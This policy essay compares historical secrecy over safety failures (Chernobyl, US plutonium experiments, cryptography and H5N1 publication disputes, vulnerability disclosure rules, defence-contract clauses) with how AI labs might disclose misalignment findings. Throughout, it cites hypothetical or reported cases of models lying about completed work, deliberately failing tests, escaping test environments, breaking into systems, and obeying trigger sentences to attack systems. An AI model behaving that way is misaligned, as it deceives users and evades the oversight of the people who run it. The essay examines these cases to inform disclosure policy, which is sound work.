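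On 26 April 1986, during a test at Chernobyl's fourth unit, the operating reactivity margin fell to the equivalent of about eight control rods. The operators probably did not know this, because the computer that calculated the margin had become unreliable. They pressed the emergency shutdown button at 1:23:40 a.m., and three seconds later alarms warned that power was rising too fast. INSAG-7 concludes that the descending rods were probably a decisive factor in the explosion, though it accepts that nobody may ever know for certain.

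Secrecy explains only part of what went wrong. Engineers discovered the control rod fault in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the Chernobyl unit that later exploded. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about the fault and promised to modify the rods, but did not do so. The plants also did not adopt the temporary precautions he had recommended. Many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never occur. Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was part of the ministry responsible for the design, so it was badly placed to force a change.

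The Soviet government also withheld information after the disaster. V. P. Volkov, a reactor safety specialist, blamed the design within five days and wrote to the country's leaders on 9 May. In August, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the main cause was an extremely unlikely series of violations by the operators. They conceded that the steam problem had made the accident worse, as the Los Angeles Times reported at the time in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. But they did not disclose the control rod fault, which Soviet experts first acknowledged abroad in 1987.

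The IAEA advisers largely accepted the Soviet account in 1986. In INSAG-7, they later put more of the blame on the reactor's design and found that several supposed violations had not broken any rules. They still thought the operators had made serious errors of judgement. They also concluded that poor communication had left Chernobyl's staff unaware of what had caused the Leningrad accident.

INSAG-7 does not establish why officials gave a false cause for Leningrad. It describes weak regulation, pressure to keep producing electricity and a general neglect of safety, but no military secret that would have justified withholding information from plant managers. Of the four cases, this one has the strongest evidence that silence contributed to deaths. The 1991 commission thought the fixes engineers proposed after finding the rod fault might have prevented the disaster. Less than seven weeks after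 the explosion, officials announced several of the main fixes, including a higher minimum number of rods.

### Human experiments and the fear of lawsuits

During and just after the Second World War, doctors working for the American atomic bomb programme injected plutonium into hospital patients to see how the body distributed and excreted it. They did not expect the injections to help the patients. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over the programme in January 1947 and had to decide what to do with the reports on the injections.

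In the 1990s, President Bill Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) reconstructed that decision from internal files. The programme's former deputy medical director had recommended releasing one report because it contained nothing protected by the declassification rules. According to ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction*, a reviewer at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) refused in February 1947, warning of a "devastating lawsuit" and bad publicity. That summer, the heads of biology and health at a government laboratory advised that release would not harm the national interest, but the AEC kept the report secret.

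In a memo of 17 April 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood turned this into general guidance. He asked staff to withhold any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to classify documents on such work as secret. ACHRE found that in 1949, AEC staff who dealt with publicity and insurance claims were still reviewing medical papers before release. Yet Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) reports that officials said for decades that the secrecy served only national security.

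To prevent further abuses, the AEC's general manager required in 1947 that future experiments offer some hope of helping the patient and that the patient consent. But the AEC applied the same requirements when deciding which reports on past experiments to declassify. The plutonium injections had not met them, so those reports stayed secret. Raising the standard for new research gave officials another reason to hide earlier failures. A government that set strict alignment standards for AI could create a similar incentive if it also controlled the release of past test results.

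Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) officials and the doctors knew about the radiation experiments, but the public did not. The AEC had no record that the patients had given informed consent. Secrecy made it harder for patients and their families to seek compensation, and it damaged trust in the government. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments judged that radiation had probably done less physical harm than the harm caused by secrecy and later dishonesty, according to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995). The committee's final report also covered deliberate releases of radiation into the environment.

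### When a bad reputation looks like a security threat

One test of whether secrecy protected a real secret is whether officials could have described the failure without revealing anything an enemy could use. The Air Force could have done this with a few deletions. Soviet officials could have told plant managers, who worked with the reactor every day, why the Leningrad accident happened. The AEC's own advisers had found no secret to remove. The full Windscale report is the hardest case because the fire was connected to bomb production, but Macmillan could have published the report's criticisms of the Authority without describing the bomb material.

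Officials may sincerely see no difference between avoiding embarrassment and protecting national security, though. ACHRE suggests that some AEC staff may have thought bad publicity was a danger to national security. If a weapons programme is vital to the country and depends on public support, anything that undermines that support can seem to help the enemy. Macmillan reasoned similarly, because Britain's reputation for competence affected whether it would get American nuclear help.

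This is why a ban on classifying information to avoid embarrassment offers limited protection. Presidential orders have restricted classification to national security since 1951, yet ACHRE found that officials in the early 1970s were reportedly still citing public relations as a reason to withhold details of the plutonium injections. Officials also told researchers that a subject wasn't classified but that they should keep it from the press. An official who believes that the country must lead in AI could sincerely see a report of a deceptive American model as helping China, even if China could learn little from it.

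### How far the cases apply to AI labs

All four cases are well known because the secrecy eventually failed and the hidden facts were embarrassing. Few people write books about accident reports that officials rightly kept secret, so these cases may be very unrepresentative.

A collection of scandals can prove that governments sometimes hide safety failures, but not how often, because some kinds of records may be more likely to come out than others. In an invented example, officials withhold 1,000 records, 900 to protect legitimate secrets and 100 to avoid embarrassment. If lawsuits and inquiries eventually expose half of the embarrassing records but only 2 percent of the others, the public will see 50 embarrassing records and 18 legitimate secrets. Embarrassment will seem to explain about three quarters of the secrecy, when it explained a tenth. The exposed records could also understate the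 problem if the worst failures are the best hidden.

Some evidence suggests that scandals make secrecy look more common than it was. The US Atomic Energy Commission had hidden experiments to avoid lawsuits, but in 1955 its medical advisers reported that less than 5 percent of its medical programme was classified, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments.

But these failures took decades to become public. The B-29 report came out after about 51 years, the full Windscale report after 30, and Haywood's memo after 47. If no comparable case involving governments and AI labs emerges in the next few years, that will be weak evidence that none exists. Frontier models are replaced within months, so disclosure decades later would not help anyone decide whether to trust one.

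Another important difference is that the state controlled the evidence in all four cases, whereas a frontier lab holds its own test results and can usually publish them before any official sees them. The lab also has rivals, customers and employees who may object to a cover-up. But private control does not guarantee openness. The AEC relied partly on university doctors, and in 1947 Andrew Dowdy of the University of Rochester asked for advance notice before the government declassified the university's part of the plutonium work. According to ACHRE, Dowdy was worried about public relations and wanted to protect a colleague from possible legal trouble. The government's secrecy suited the contractor too, and a lab with an embarrassing misalignment finding might also welcome a request to keep it quiet.

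Strategic programmes can also apply safety lessons without publishing them. In 1950 scientists compiled the results of the plutonium injections in a classified report with limited circulation. The public could not get the report until 1971, but its findings reached the people responsible for protecting workers, and its data became the basis for widespread plutonium safety procedures. A government that received misalignment findings in confidence could similarly use them to write safer rules for its own agencies, and perhaps for other labs.

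After the Leningrad accident, operators of RBMK reactors received a safety limit without the full reason for it, and they misunderstood how much it mattered. Companies and agencies that deploy AI models are in a similar position. A lab might tell them to keep a model away from certain systems without mentioning that the model had broken into similar ones during testing. Without knowing the reason, they may treat the instruction as a formality and ignore it when it becomes inconvenient.

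## Secrecy in dual-use research and software vulnerabilities

A report that an AI model broke into a company could show readers how to repeat the break-in. Researchers in cryptography, virology and software security have faced this problem for decades, because much of their work is dual-use, meaning it can be used to help or to harm. Their experience applies to a misalignment finding only if publishing the finding would give someone a dangerous capability. Often it wouldn't, so the case for secrecy is usually weaker for misalignment than it was in those fields.

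### Separating a finding from the danger

Suppose a lab finds that its model lies about having finished the work in 3 percent of its coding tasks. Attackers can't use that figure, so delaying publication would only leave the model's users without a warning. The lab can publish the figure at once, along with a description of the test, though it may want to keep the exact questions private so that later models aren't trained on them.

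An incident can be harder to publish. For example, if a model escapes from a test environment through an unknown flaw in widely used software, describing the flaw would help hackers until the software's maker fixes it. But without describing the flaw, the lab can immediately disclose that the model escaped, what its instructions were and whether it tried to hide what it had done. Those facts make the incident a misalignment finding.

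Ways of triggering misbehaviour are the hardest findings to publish safely. If a sentence makes a model ignore its instructions and attack any system it can reach, that sentence is both the best proof of the fault and the means of exploiting it. If the lab announces only that such a sentence exists, outsiders have to take its word for it. When the model runs only on the lab's own servers, the lab may soon be able to retrain it and then publish the sentence. But a lab can't recall copies of a model that people have downloaded, and the same sentence might also work on other companies' models.

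Keeping the sentence secret doesn't make the model safe, either. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) makes this point about computer systems in general. The danger comes from the flaw, and hiding one known attack doesn't stop somebody else from finding it. Security researchers have come to value papers that describe attacks, because other designers can learn what to avoid, but researchers usually release the details in stages.

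### Cryptography and voluntary review

Governments have had the most reason to restrict research when understanding an idea is almost the same as having the capability. For example, anyone who understands a paper explaining a strong new code can use that code. When university researchers began publishing such papers in the 1970s, the NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break, or would notice weaknesses in the codes they already used.

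In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers planned a symposium with several important papers on cryptography. Joseph Meyer, a member, wrote to warn that presenting them might break arms export law. He gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts that the institute went ahead, although professors presented some of their students' papers to ensure their universities' legal backing. The government took no action. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

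Two secrecy orders on patent applications caused more trouble. In 1978 George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, learned that he could go to prison for two years if he explained his encryption device to anyone but federal agents. Three engineers in Seattle received an order covering a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After protests and wide press coverage, the government withdrew Davida's order that June and the engineers' order in October.

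Neither the NSA's research directorate nor its communications security directorate thought the scrambler should be classified, according to a declassified agency document quoted in Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). One official pointed out that it was too late for secrecy because so many similar systems were already public. The order still kept the engineers from talking about their invention for months.

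In 1980 the NSA also told the National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds university research, that publishing the likely results of two grant proposals would seriously harm national security. The proposals came from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the widely used RSA code. The foundation funded both, but Adleman's grant required him to report any result that might need classifying and to withhold it for up to 60 days while officials decided. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to that wording and negotiated a different version.

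A committee of nine, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel, then looked for a compromise. It rejected the idea of making authors submit their papers to the NSA, partly because it couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. None of its members had sought a security clearance for the work. It recommended a voluntary system instead. Authors could send a paper to the NSA when they sent it to a journal, and the agency would explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask a panel of five to review the paper, but nobody had to accept the panel's view.

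By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers in this way. It saw a national security problem in only two, and resolved both to everyone's satisfaction. This is an encouraging precedent, because reviewers with strong views about secrecy still let nearly everything through. It's limited evidence, though, since authors who expected the NSA to object could choose not to send their papers. Davida, who sat on the committee, voted against the plan because he expected a voluntary system to lead to a compulsory one. The NSA was also dissatisfied, because it worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through and do serious damage.

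Wallerstein doubted that the system would suit other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood their work as well as anyone. Frontier AI also has only a few leading companies, but the NSA's expertise in codes and hacking doesn't make it a good judge of whether a report on deception is dangerous. The bigger difference is that AI companies would depend more on the reviewer than mathematicians did. A mathematician could ignore the NSA and publish, but an AI company that has seen the government force a rival's best model offline may not feel free to refuse a polite request.

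### The Corson report and the rule of 1985

Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired a panel on the wider question of secrecy in science. The panel's report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met all of these conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
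- It has direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military advantage from it in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or any other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

AI is developing rapidly, but a report that a model lies to its users has no direct military use and would not quickly give a rival an advantage, so it falls well outside what the panel wanted to restrict. Attack code written by a disobedient model would come much closer to what the panel had in mind.

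For the few borderline cases, the panel suggested agreements that would give an agency 60 days to ask for changes to a paper but no power to require them. It also wanted the government to record and count every restriction it imposed through such agreements. Officials could include both terms in early-access agreements with AI labs. A public count would make it harder for a lab to blame its own silence on government restrictions.

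President Ronald Reagan adopted a similar approach for federally funded science in September 1985. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known as NSDD-189, states that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency must classify the work, and it should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. Researchers therefore know the terms before they begin, and officials can't simply ask them to keep an unclassified result private.

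The directive makes an exception for restrictions that other statutes impose, which leaves room for export law. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, published soon afterward in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out this loophole in the directive and in the memorandum sent with it to cabinet officers.

NSDD-189 also does little for frontier labs. It covers federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, and it distinguishes fundamental research from industrial development, whose results companies ordinarily keep to themselves. The rule would help a professor with a federal grant to study deceptive AI, but probably not a company testing its own product at its own expense. Professors usually have no access to unreleased models, so the American policy that most favours open research doesn't cover many of the most important findings about misalignment.

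### The bird flu papers

The best-known dispute of this kind began in September 2011. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't pass from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had done similar work, and the two teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

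American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the papers. In December 2011 its members voted unanimously against publishing either in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. They wanted the journals to report the main result, that H5N1 could become a pandemic virus, but omit the details needed to repeat the experiments.

*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the board had no legal power over the journals. The journals held the papers anyway. *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes them as waiting on a non-binding recommendation. A government doesn't always need a gag order, because advice from a respected body can delay publication for months.

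The NSABB changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, hearing from the scientists and receiving a classified briefing. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions with some scientific clarifications.

The majority concluded that the papers were not "immediately enabling". The mutations didn't appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The majority also thought the details would help health officials, who could look for the same mutations in wild viruses. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper did enable near-term misuse. They also doubted that health officials could use the details soon, because existing surveillance couldn't detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread.

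Whether a paper is immediately enabling seems a good test for misalignment findings too. The test depends on what a reader could soon do with the information, whereas officials can call almost anything about a powerful AI model sensitive. By this test, reporting how often a model deceives is harmless, but publishing working attack code may be dangerous until a fix is available.

Redaction can also keep information from people who need it. In this case, the board later thought health officials might need the same details it had first wanted to remove. Similarly, if a lab reveals only that its model deliberately failed a test, other labs may not know what to look for in their own records. The board wanted a secure way to share the sensitive details with people who had a legitimate need for them, but none existed. AI labs can already share transcripts with outside evaluators under agreements,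 so they have less excuse for keeping the details entirely to themselves.

### The Dutch export licence

Many Dutch officials wanted to block Fouchier's paper but lacked a suitable law and saw an export licence as their only option, according to slides from UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office. On 7 March 2012 the health minister told parliament that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required a permit, as CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reported.

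Fouchier at first intended to submit his H5N1 paper without an export licence, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). He risked up to six years in prison. He soon applied under protest, and the Dutch government granted the licence in April 2012.

Erasmus then went to court to establish that scientists shouldn't need export licences to publish. A district court sided with the government in September 2013. In 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling, but only because Erasmus already had its licence and so had no grounds for complaint. In Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), Koos van der Bruggen, a specialist in the ethics of biological research, said that most people thought scientists still had to apply for a licence. European rules exempt fundamental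 research, but neither he nor the appeals court could say whether Fouchier's work qualified.

Four years of dispute therefore did not clarify what scientists could publish. To get an answer, a scientist has to refuse to apply for a licence and go to court before publishing, which few people would do for one paper. An AI lab in a similar position would probably comply too. Officials can use a power even if it is poorly suited to the problem, and the US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 also relied on export law.

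### American policy in 2026

The NSABB had urged the government to spot dangerous research early, rather than when a paper was ready to publish. American policy has since gone much further. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to pause or review studies that might make pathogens more dangerous. In July 2026 the White House issued a 12-page policy that bars federal funding for seven kinds of research, including work that could help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system. It also bars funding for "mirror life", microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms.

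Huxiu's Chinese-language article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) describes new US rules on high-risk pathogen research. An independent body will review projects that might fall under the ban. Scientists who break the rules could lose their grants and become ineligible for new federal life-science funding for five years. The policy seems to cover every pathogen, not just those that could cause a pandemic. Officials stopped 40 projects in 2025, and all of them remain on hold. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

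Even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, told Huxiu's source that the policy could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all infectious disease research.

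The government can't extend the funding ban to privately funded work unless Congress acts. But a similar approach to AI would reduce disclosure even if labs remained free to publish. If officials discouraged labs from testing whether their models could escape human control, the labs would have fewer findings to disclose to anyone, including the government. Stopping these tests wouldn't prevent a danger from being created, as stopping a virus experiment can, because the model would already exist and any fault in it would go undetected.

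### How security researchers disclose flaws

Computer security has the most routine system for handling dangerous findings. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to release a fix, and then publishes. *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google's researchers allow 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

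The deadline gives the maker time, but it also pushes the maker to act, because a company that could keep a flaw secret forever would have less reason to hurry. Landolt and colleagues describe earlier economic work which found that the best deadline is long enough for the maker to write a fix but short enough to force it to act.

Delaying publication of technical details until a flaw is fixed would work well for an incident in which a misaligned model used an unknown software flaw. The lab could still report the incident itself immediately. It would not need to delay publishing how often a model deceives. But someone has to set a deadline for publication. An outsider who finds a software flaw can threaten to publish if the maker does nothing. A frontier lab usually finds the misalignment in its own model, so no outsider knows to set a deadline.

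Advances in AI also make long delays harder to justify. Coordinated disclosure works best when attackers don't know about the flaw, when the maker can fix it before others find it, and when attackers need time to work out the flaw from the fix. Landolt and colleagues note that AI agents weaken all three conditions, and that turning a fix into an attack now takes hours instead of days or weeks. A finding that a lab hopes to keep secret for a year may become known within a month.

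Governments complicate the system because their own hackers want unfixed flaws. When American government agencies discover a serious flaw, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide case by case whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for use against foreign targets. The government published a charter for the process in November 2017, and Britain, Canada and Australia have also disclosed some of their procedures. Scott and colleagues add that public documents don't explain well what happens to flaws the American government learns about through information-sharing schemes.

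A spy agency has little use for the fact that a model cheats on coding tests, but it could use a sentence that makes a foreign ministry's AI system disobey its owner. If the same sentence worked on American models, officials would have to choose between warning people at home and keeping it secret for use against foreign systems. A lab that reported the sentence confidentially, only to the government, would leave that choice to them.

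### China's 48-hour rule

China has treated software flaws as strategic property more openly than any of these countries. In 2017 the head of Qihoo 360, a large Chinese security company, called them "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China". Around the same time, the authorities stopped Chinese researchers from attending foreign hacking competitions, where they had won large prizes for revealing flaws in popular products.

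A rule that took effect on 1 September 2021 went further. Companies doing business in China must report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. Researchers can't normally publish a flaw before a fix is available, and they can't release code that exploits it or exaggerate how serious it is. Nobody outside the government can be sure what counts as exaggeration, so even an accurate warning carries some risk.

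*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traces where the reports go. The ministry must share them with the police ministry and with China's national computer emergency centre. The centre's partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, and a military contractor with links to the hacking of the American health insurer Anthem. A report meant to get a flaw fixed can therefore reach people who would rather exploit it.

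Critics predicted this before the rule took effect. Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who later reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, warned in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* (2021) that the rule could give the Chinese government early access to flaws in foreign products too. Since May 2022 the United States has required American companies to get a licence before disclosing certain flaws to organisations with ties to the Chinese government, according to Linklaters' *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place*.

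The best-known case came within three months. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, privately told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that Apache maintains. By some estimates the flaw affected a tenth of the world's digital systems. Chen had told the people best placed to fix it, as coordinated disclosure requires. In December the industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company hadn't told the ministry quickly enough.

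It's unclear whether officials relied on the new rule or a clause in Alibaba's contract, and the company was already in trouble with the government over competition law. Still, other Chinese companies could easily conclude that they should tell the state first. An AI lab that warned a rival about a dangerous fault before telling its own government might fear the same treatment.

### What researchers measured after the rule

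Scott and colleagues tested whether the rule led Chinese researchers to report fewer flaws to foreign companies. They collected public records in which five companies credited the people who had found flaws in their products. They looked for changes at three dates: July 2020, when a draft became public; July 2021, when the government published the rule; and September 2021, when it took effect.

| Company | Records | Change in credits to Chinese organisations |
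|---|---|---|
| Apple | 14,740 | No significant change |
| Microsoft | 4,355 | 61 percent below the forecast from July 2020 |
| Red Hat | 3,307 | No significant change at the three dates |
| VMware | 1,363 | No significant change |
| F5 | 335 | No Chinese organisations credited at any time |

Microsoft's credits to Chinese organisations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July. They then averaged about 11 a month, compared with about 27 in a statistical forecast based on earlier months and on reports from elsewhere.

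But most of the fall came from Qihoo 360, which accounted for 691 of the 1,090 Chinese credits before July 2020 and only 11 of the 230 afterwards. On 5 June 2020 the US Commerce Department had put Qihoo on the Entity List, which restricts trade with listed foreign companies. Scott and colleagues think this explains the fall much better than the draft rule does. Tencent's credits also fell, from 190 to 11, but not until a few months later.

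When credits to Chinese sources fell, reports without a named Chinese source rose by a similar amount, so some of the apparently missing reports may have been flaws that Qihoo had already reported and Microsoft fixed without crediting it. Even so, the clearest change in these records followed an American security measure against Qihoo, not a Chinese duty to report flaws. For AI labs, this suggests that a government's actions against a company could affect disclosure more than any rule about disclosure.

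Cary and Del Rosso found a much larger change inside China. One public Chinese database listed a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems, which run factories and power plants, in each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. They suspect that the database was waiting for fixes before publishing, and that the makers weren't getting the ministry's reports and so couldn't fix the flaws. One foreign company told them that it was receiving far fewer reports from China, and that it reported its own flaws to the ministry but got no reports back.

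These results don't necessarily conflict. Chinese researchers could have kept reporting flaws to Apple while flaws in industrial equipment went to the ministry and weren't made public. The Chinese database is consistent with flaws being disclosed to the government instead of the public. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* gives this some support, because Microsoft saw Chinese hacking groups using more previously unknown flaws and thought the rule was the likely reason. Cary and Del Rosso accept that less than a year of data doesn't establish a trend, and the foreign company's experience is a single anecdote.

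The evidence that the rule had little effect abroad is also weak. The companies' records list only the researchers they credited, and a Chinese researcher worried about the rule might ask to stay anonymous. The recorded date is often when a flaw was fixed rather than when it was reported. The averages for Microsoft imply that the comparison covered about 20 months, only about six of them after the rule took effect. The records would also miss any researcher who found a flaw and told nobody, or told only the ministry, which doesn't publish its database.

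## What defence contractors and their employees may disclose

American defence contractors must tell the government about fraud, cyber incidents and some defective parts, but they often need its permission to tell the public anything about their work. These reporting duties would not cover most misalignment findings. If a frontier lab with a Pentagon contract discovered that its model lies, these rules might not require it to tell officials, but it could still need their approval to tell anyone else.

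The rules come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most federal purchasing, and from the Pentagon's supplement to it, the DFARS. President Trump ordered a rewrite of the system in April 2025. Agencies have applied much of the new text through temporary memos while they draft permanent rules, and the government was still asking companies for ideas in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *The government is asking industry to help rewrite how it buys technology* (2026). Four duties matter most for misalignment:

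| Duty | Who learns of the problem | Would a deceptive model trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Get approval before releasing contract information | Nobody outside, until an official agrees | Yes, if the finding concerns the contract |
| Report certain crimes and false claims | The agency's inspector general and contracting officer | Only if people commit fraud, for example to cover it up |
| Report cyber incidents within 72 hours | The Pentagon | Only if the model affects protected data or systems |
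| Report defective parts | Agencies and other contractors | Probably not |

### Permission to publish

The approval clause, DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), covers unclassified information about "any part of this contract or any program related to this contract". A contractor can't release such information to anyone outside the company, including independent evaluators, rival labs and newspapers, with three exceptions. It can release the information if the contracting officer (the official who manages the contract) approves in writing, if the information is already public, or if officials have agreed in writing that the project is fundamental research under the 1985 directive on open science.

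Suppose a lab adapts a model to help the Navy plan repairs and finds that it invents inspection results. To publish this finding, the lab must tell the contracting officer what it wants to release, in what form and why, at least 10 business days in advance. The clause doesn't limit the grounds for refusal, and it sets no deadline for a reply, so an official can block publication by not answering. An outside evaluator hired as a subcontractor must send its own request through the lab, even when it wants to publish a failure of the lab's model.

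The clause doesn't appear in every contract. The Pentagon's 2026 *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* tells officials to include it when a contractor will see or produce unclassified information that may be too sensitive for the public. The same rules let Pentagon staff who oversee a programme from a contractor's premises keep control of their work products. If one of them takes notes on a model misbehaving, the lab has no right to publish those notes.

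The clause's reach is less clear when a lab sells the same model to the Pentagon and to the public. The lab could argue that its ordinary product tests are unrelated to the contract, while a cautious official might reply that any fault in the model also concerns the military programme. The lab can avoid this dispute by publishing before it signs, because the clause exempts information that is already public. That gives labs a reason to publish early, but it doesn't help with faults they discover after the military work has begun.

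Few companies ask for permission. The Pentagon expects about 415 responses a year under this clause from 280 companies, according to PolicyRisk's *Defense Department Extends Administrative Data Collection Again* (2026), a summary of a federal notice. It expects paperwork on foreign purchases from more than 39,000. The number under this clause may be low because most contracts lack it, because most contractors have nothing they want to publish, or because some publish without asking. The estimate doesn't include how many requests officials refuse, so we can't tell from it how often the clause keeps safety problems from the public.

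### Fraud and false claims

FAR's *Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct* (2021) requires a contractor to tell the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, when it has credible evidence of certain wrongdoing connected with the contract. The wrongdoing must be a federal crime involving fraud, conflict of interest, bribery or illegal gifts, or a violation of the False Claims Act, which penalises knowingly making false claims for government money. It must also have been committed by a principal, employee, agent or subcontractor of the company. The clause defines an agent as an "individual" with authority to act for the organisation, which is hard to apply to a model, so a model that lies to a soldier does not trigger the duty.

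People who cover up a model's misconduct might violate the False Claims Act. Suppose a contract requires accurate maintenance reports, and a manager who knows that the model makes some of them up certifies that it meets the requirement so that the lab gets paid. The manager's lie is the one that matters legally. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that, even without an explicit certificate, a company can make a false claim by billing for specific goods or services while leaving out important violations.

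But the omission has to be material, meaning it could affect the decision to pay. The court added that if officials knew about a violation and paid anyway, their payment is strong evidence that the violation wasn't material. A lab that privately tells its contracting officer about a deceptive model, and keeps getting paid, therefore gains a good defence against a later fraud case. Telling the public as well would add little to that defence.

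The government also promises to treat fraud disclosures as confidential if the company marks them confidential, and to notify the company before releasing them under the Freedom of Information Act. The rewrite keeps most of this in place. According to *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to a rule proposed in June 2026, the new text retains the requirement for ethics codes. It would also give companies up to 60 days to defend the confidentiality markings on their bids, and officials couldn't ignore a disputed marking until the company had used its remedies. A lab that put unpublished misalignment results in a bid could use this process to delay their release for months.

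Companies that sell commercial products don't have to run the clause's full compliance programme, which includes an internal hotline for employees to report suspected fraud. A lab that sells the Pentagon ordinary access to its commercial model must still report fraud, but it doesn't have to run a hotline.

### Cyber incidents

DFARS's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) is the clause most likely to apply to a misaligned model. It defines a cyber incident as action through computer networks that compromises or could harm a system or its data. The definition doesn't require a human intruder, so if a model escapes from a test environment and reads protected Navy files on the lab's network, the lab must tell the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it.

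The duty to report applies when an incident affects protected defence information, an unclassified contractor system that holds such information, or the contractor's ability to provide support that the military has designated as critical. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have required a report only if it met one of those conditions. A model that lies about finishing a coding task would fall outside the clause, because it hasn't compromised anything.

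When the duty does apply, the Pentagon gets much better evidence than the public usually sees. The contractor must keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days and give investigators access to whatever else they need. The Pentagon can pass information to organisations that the problem may affect, so it could warn another lab. But the clause treats the report as information created "by or for DoD", which makes it the kind of information that officials can classify. The lab still has its own logs, though the approval clause may prevent it from releasing them.

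The 2026 rules make it less risky for a contractor to report an incident privately, because officials must not treat a reported incident, by itself, as proof that the contractor's security was inadequate. The rules include no similar assurance for a contractor that announces an incident publicly. Under the Department of War rules, officials are to include the reporting clause in all contracts except those solely for off-the-shelf commercial products, so the clause may not bind a lab that sells the Pentagon only its standard model.

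Contractors don't always tell the government the truth, either. In March 2025, the Justice Department announced that MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, would pay $4.6 million to settle a False Claims Act case. The company had told the Pentagon that it scored 104 out of 110 on a cybersecurity assessment. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that the correct score was −142, but it didn't correct the record until June 2023, after investigators had subpoenaed it. One case can't establish how common this is, but it shows why someone needs to check what companies are required to report to officials.

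### Defective parts

The fourth duty is the closest procurement law comes to a warning system for bad products. A 2019 rule requires some contractors to report counterfeit parts and serious defects to the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program, a restricted database that agencies and companies share. The rule aims to keep such items out of the supply chains of buyers who might otherwise use them in something important (Federal Register, 2019). Under the FAR, contractors must also tell the contracting officer about suspected counterfeits within 60 days.

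A version for AI would let a lab warn its competitors about a dangerous fault without publishing instructions for exploiting it. The current version almost certainly doesn't cover frontier models. Under FAR, officials may not include the clause when they buy commercial products or services through the usual commercial procedures, which is how an agency would normally buy a chatbot.

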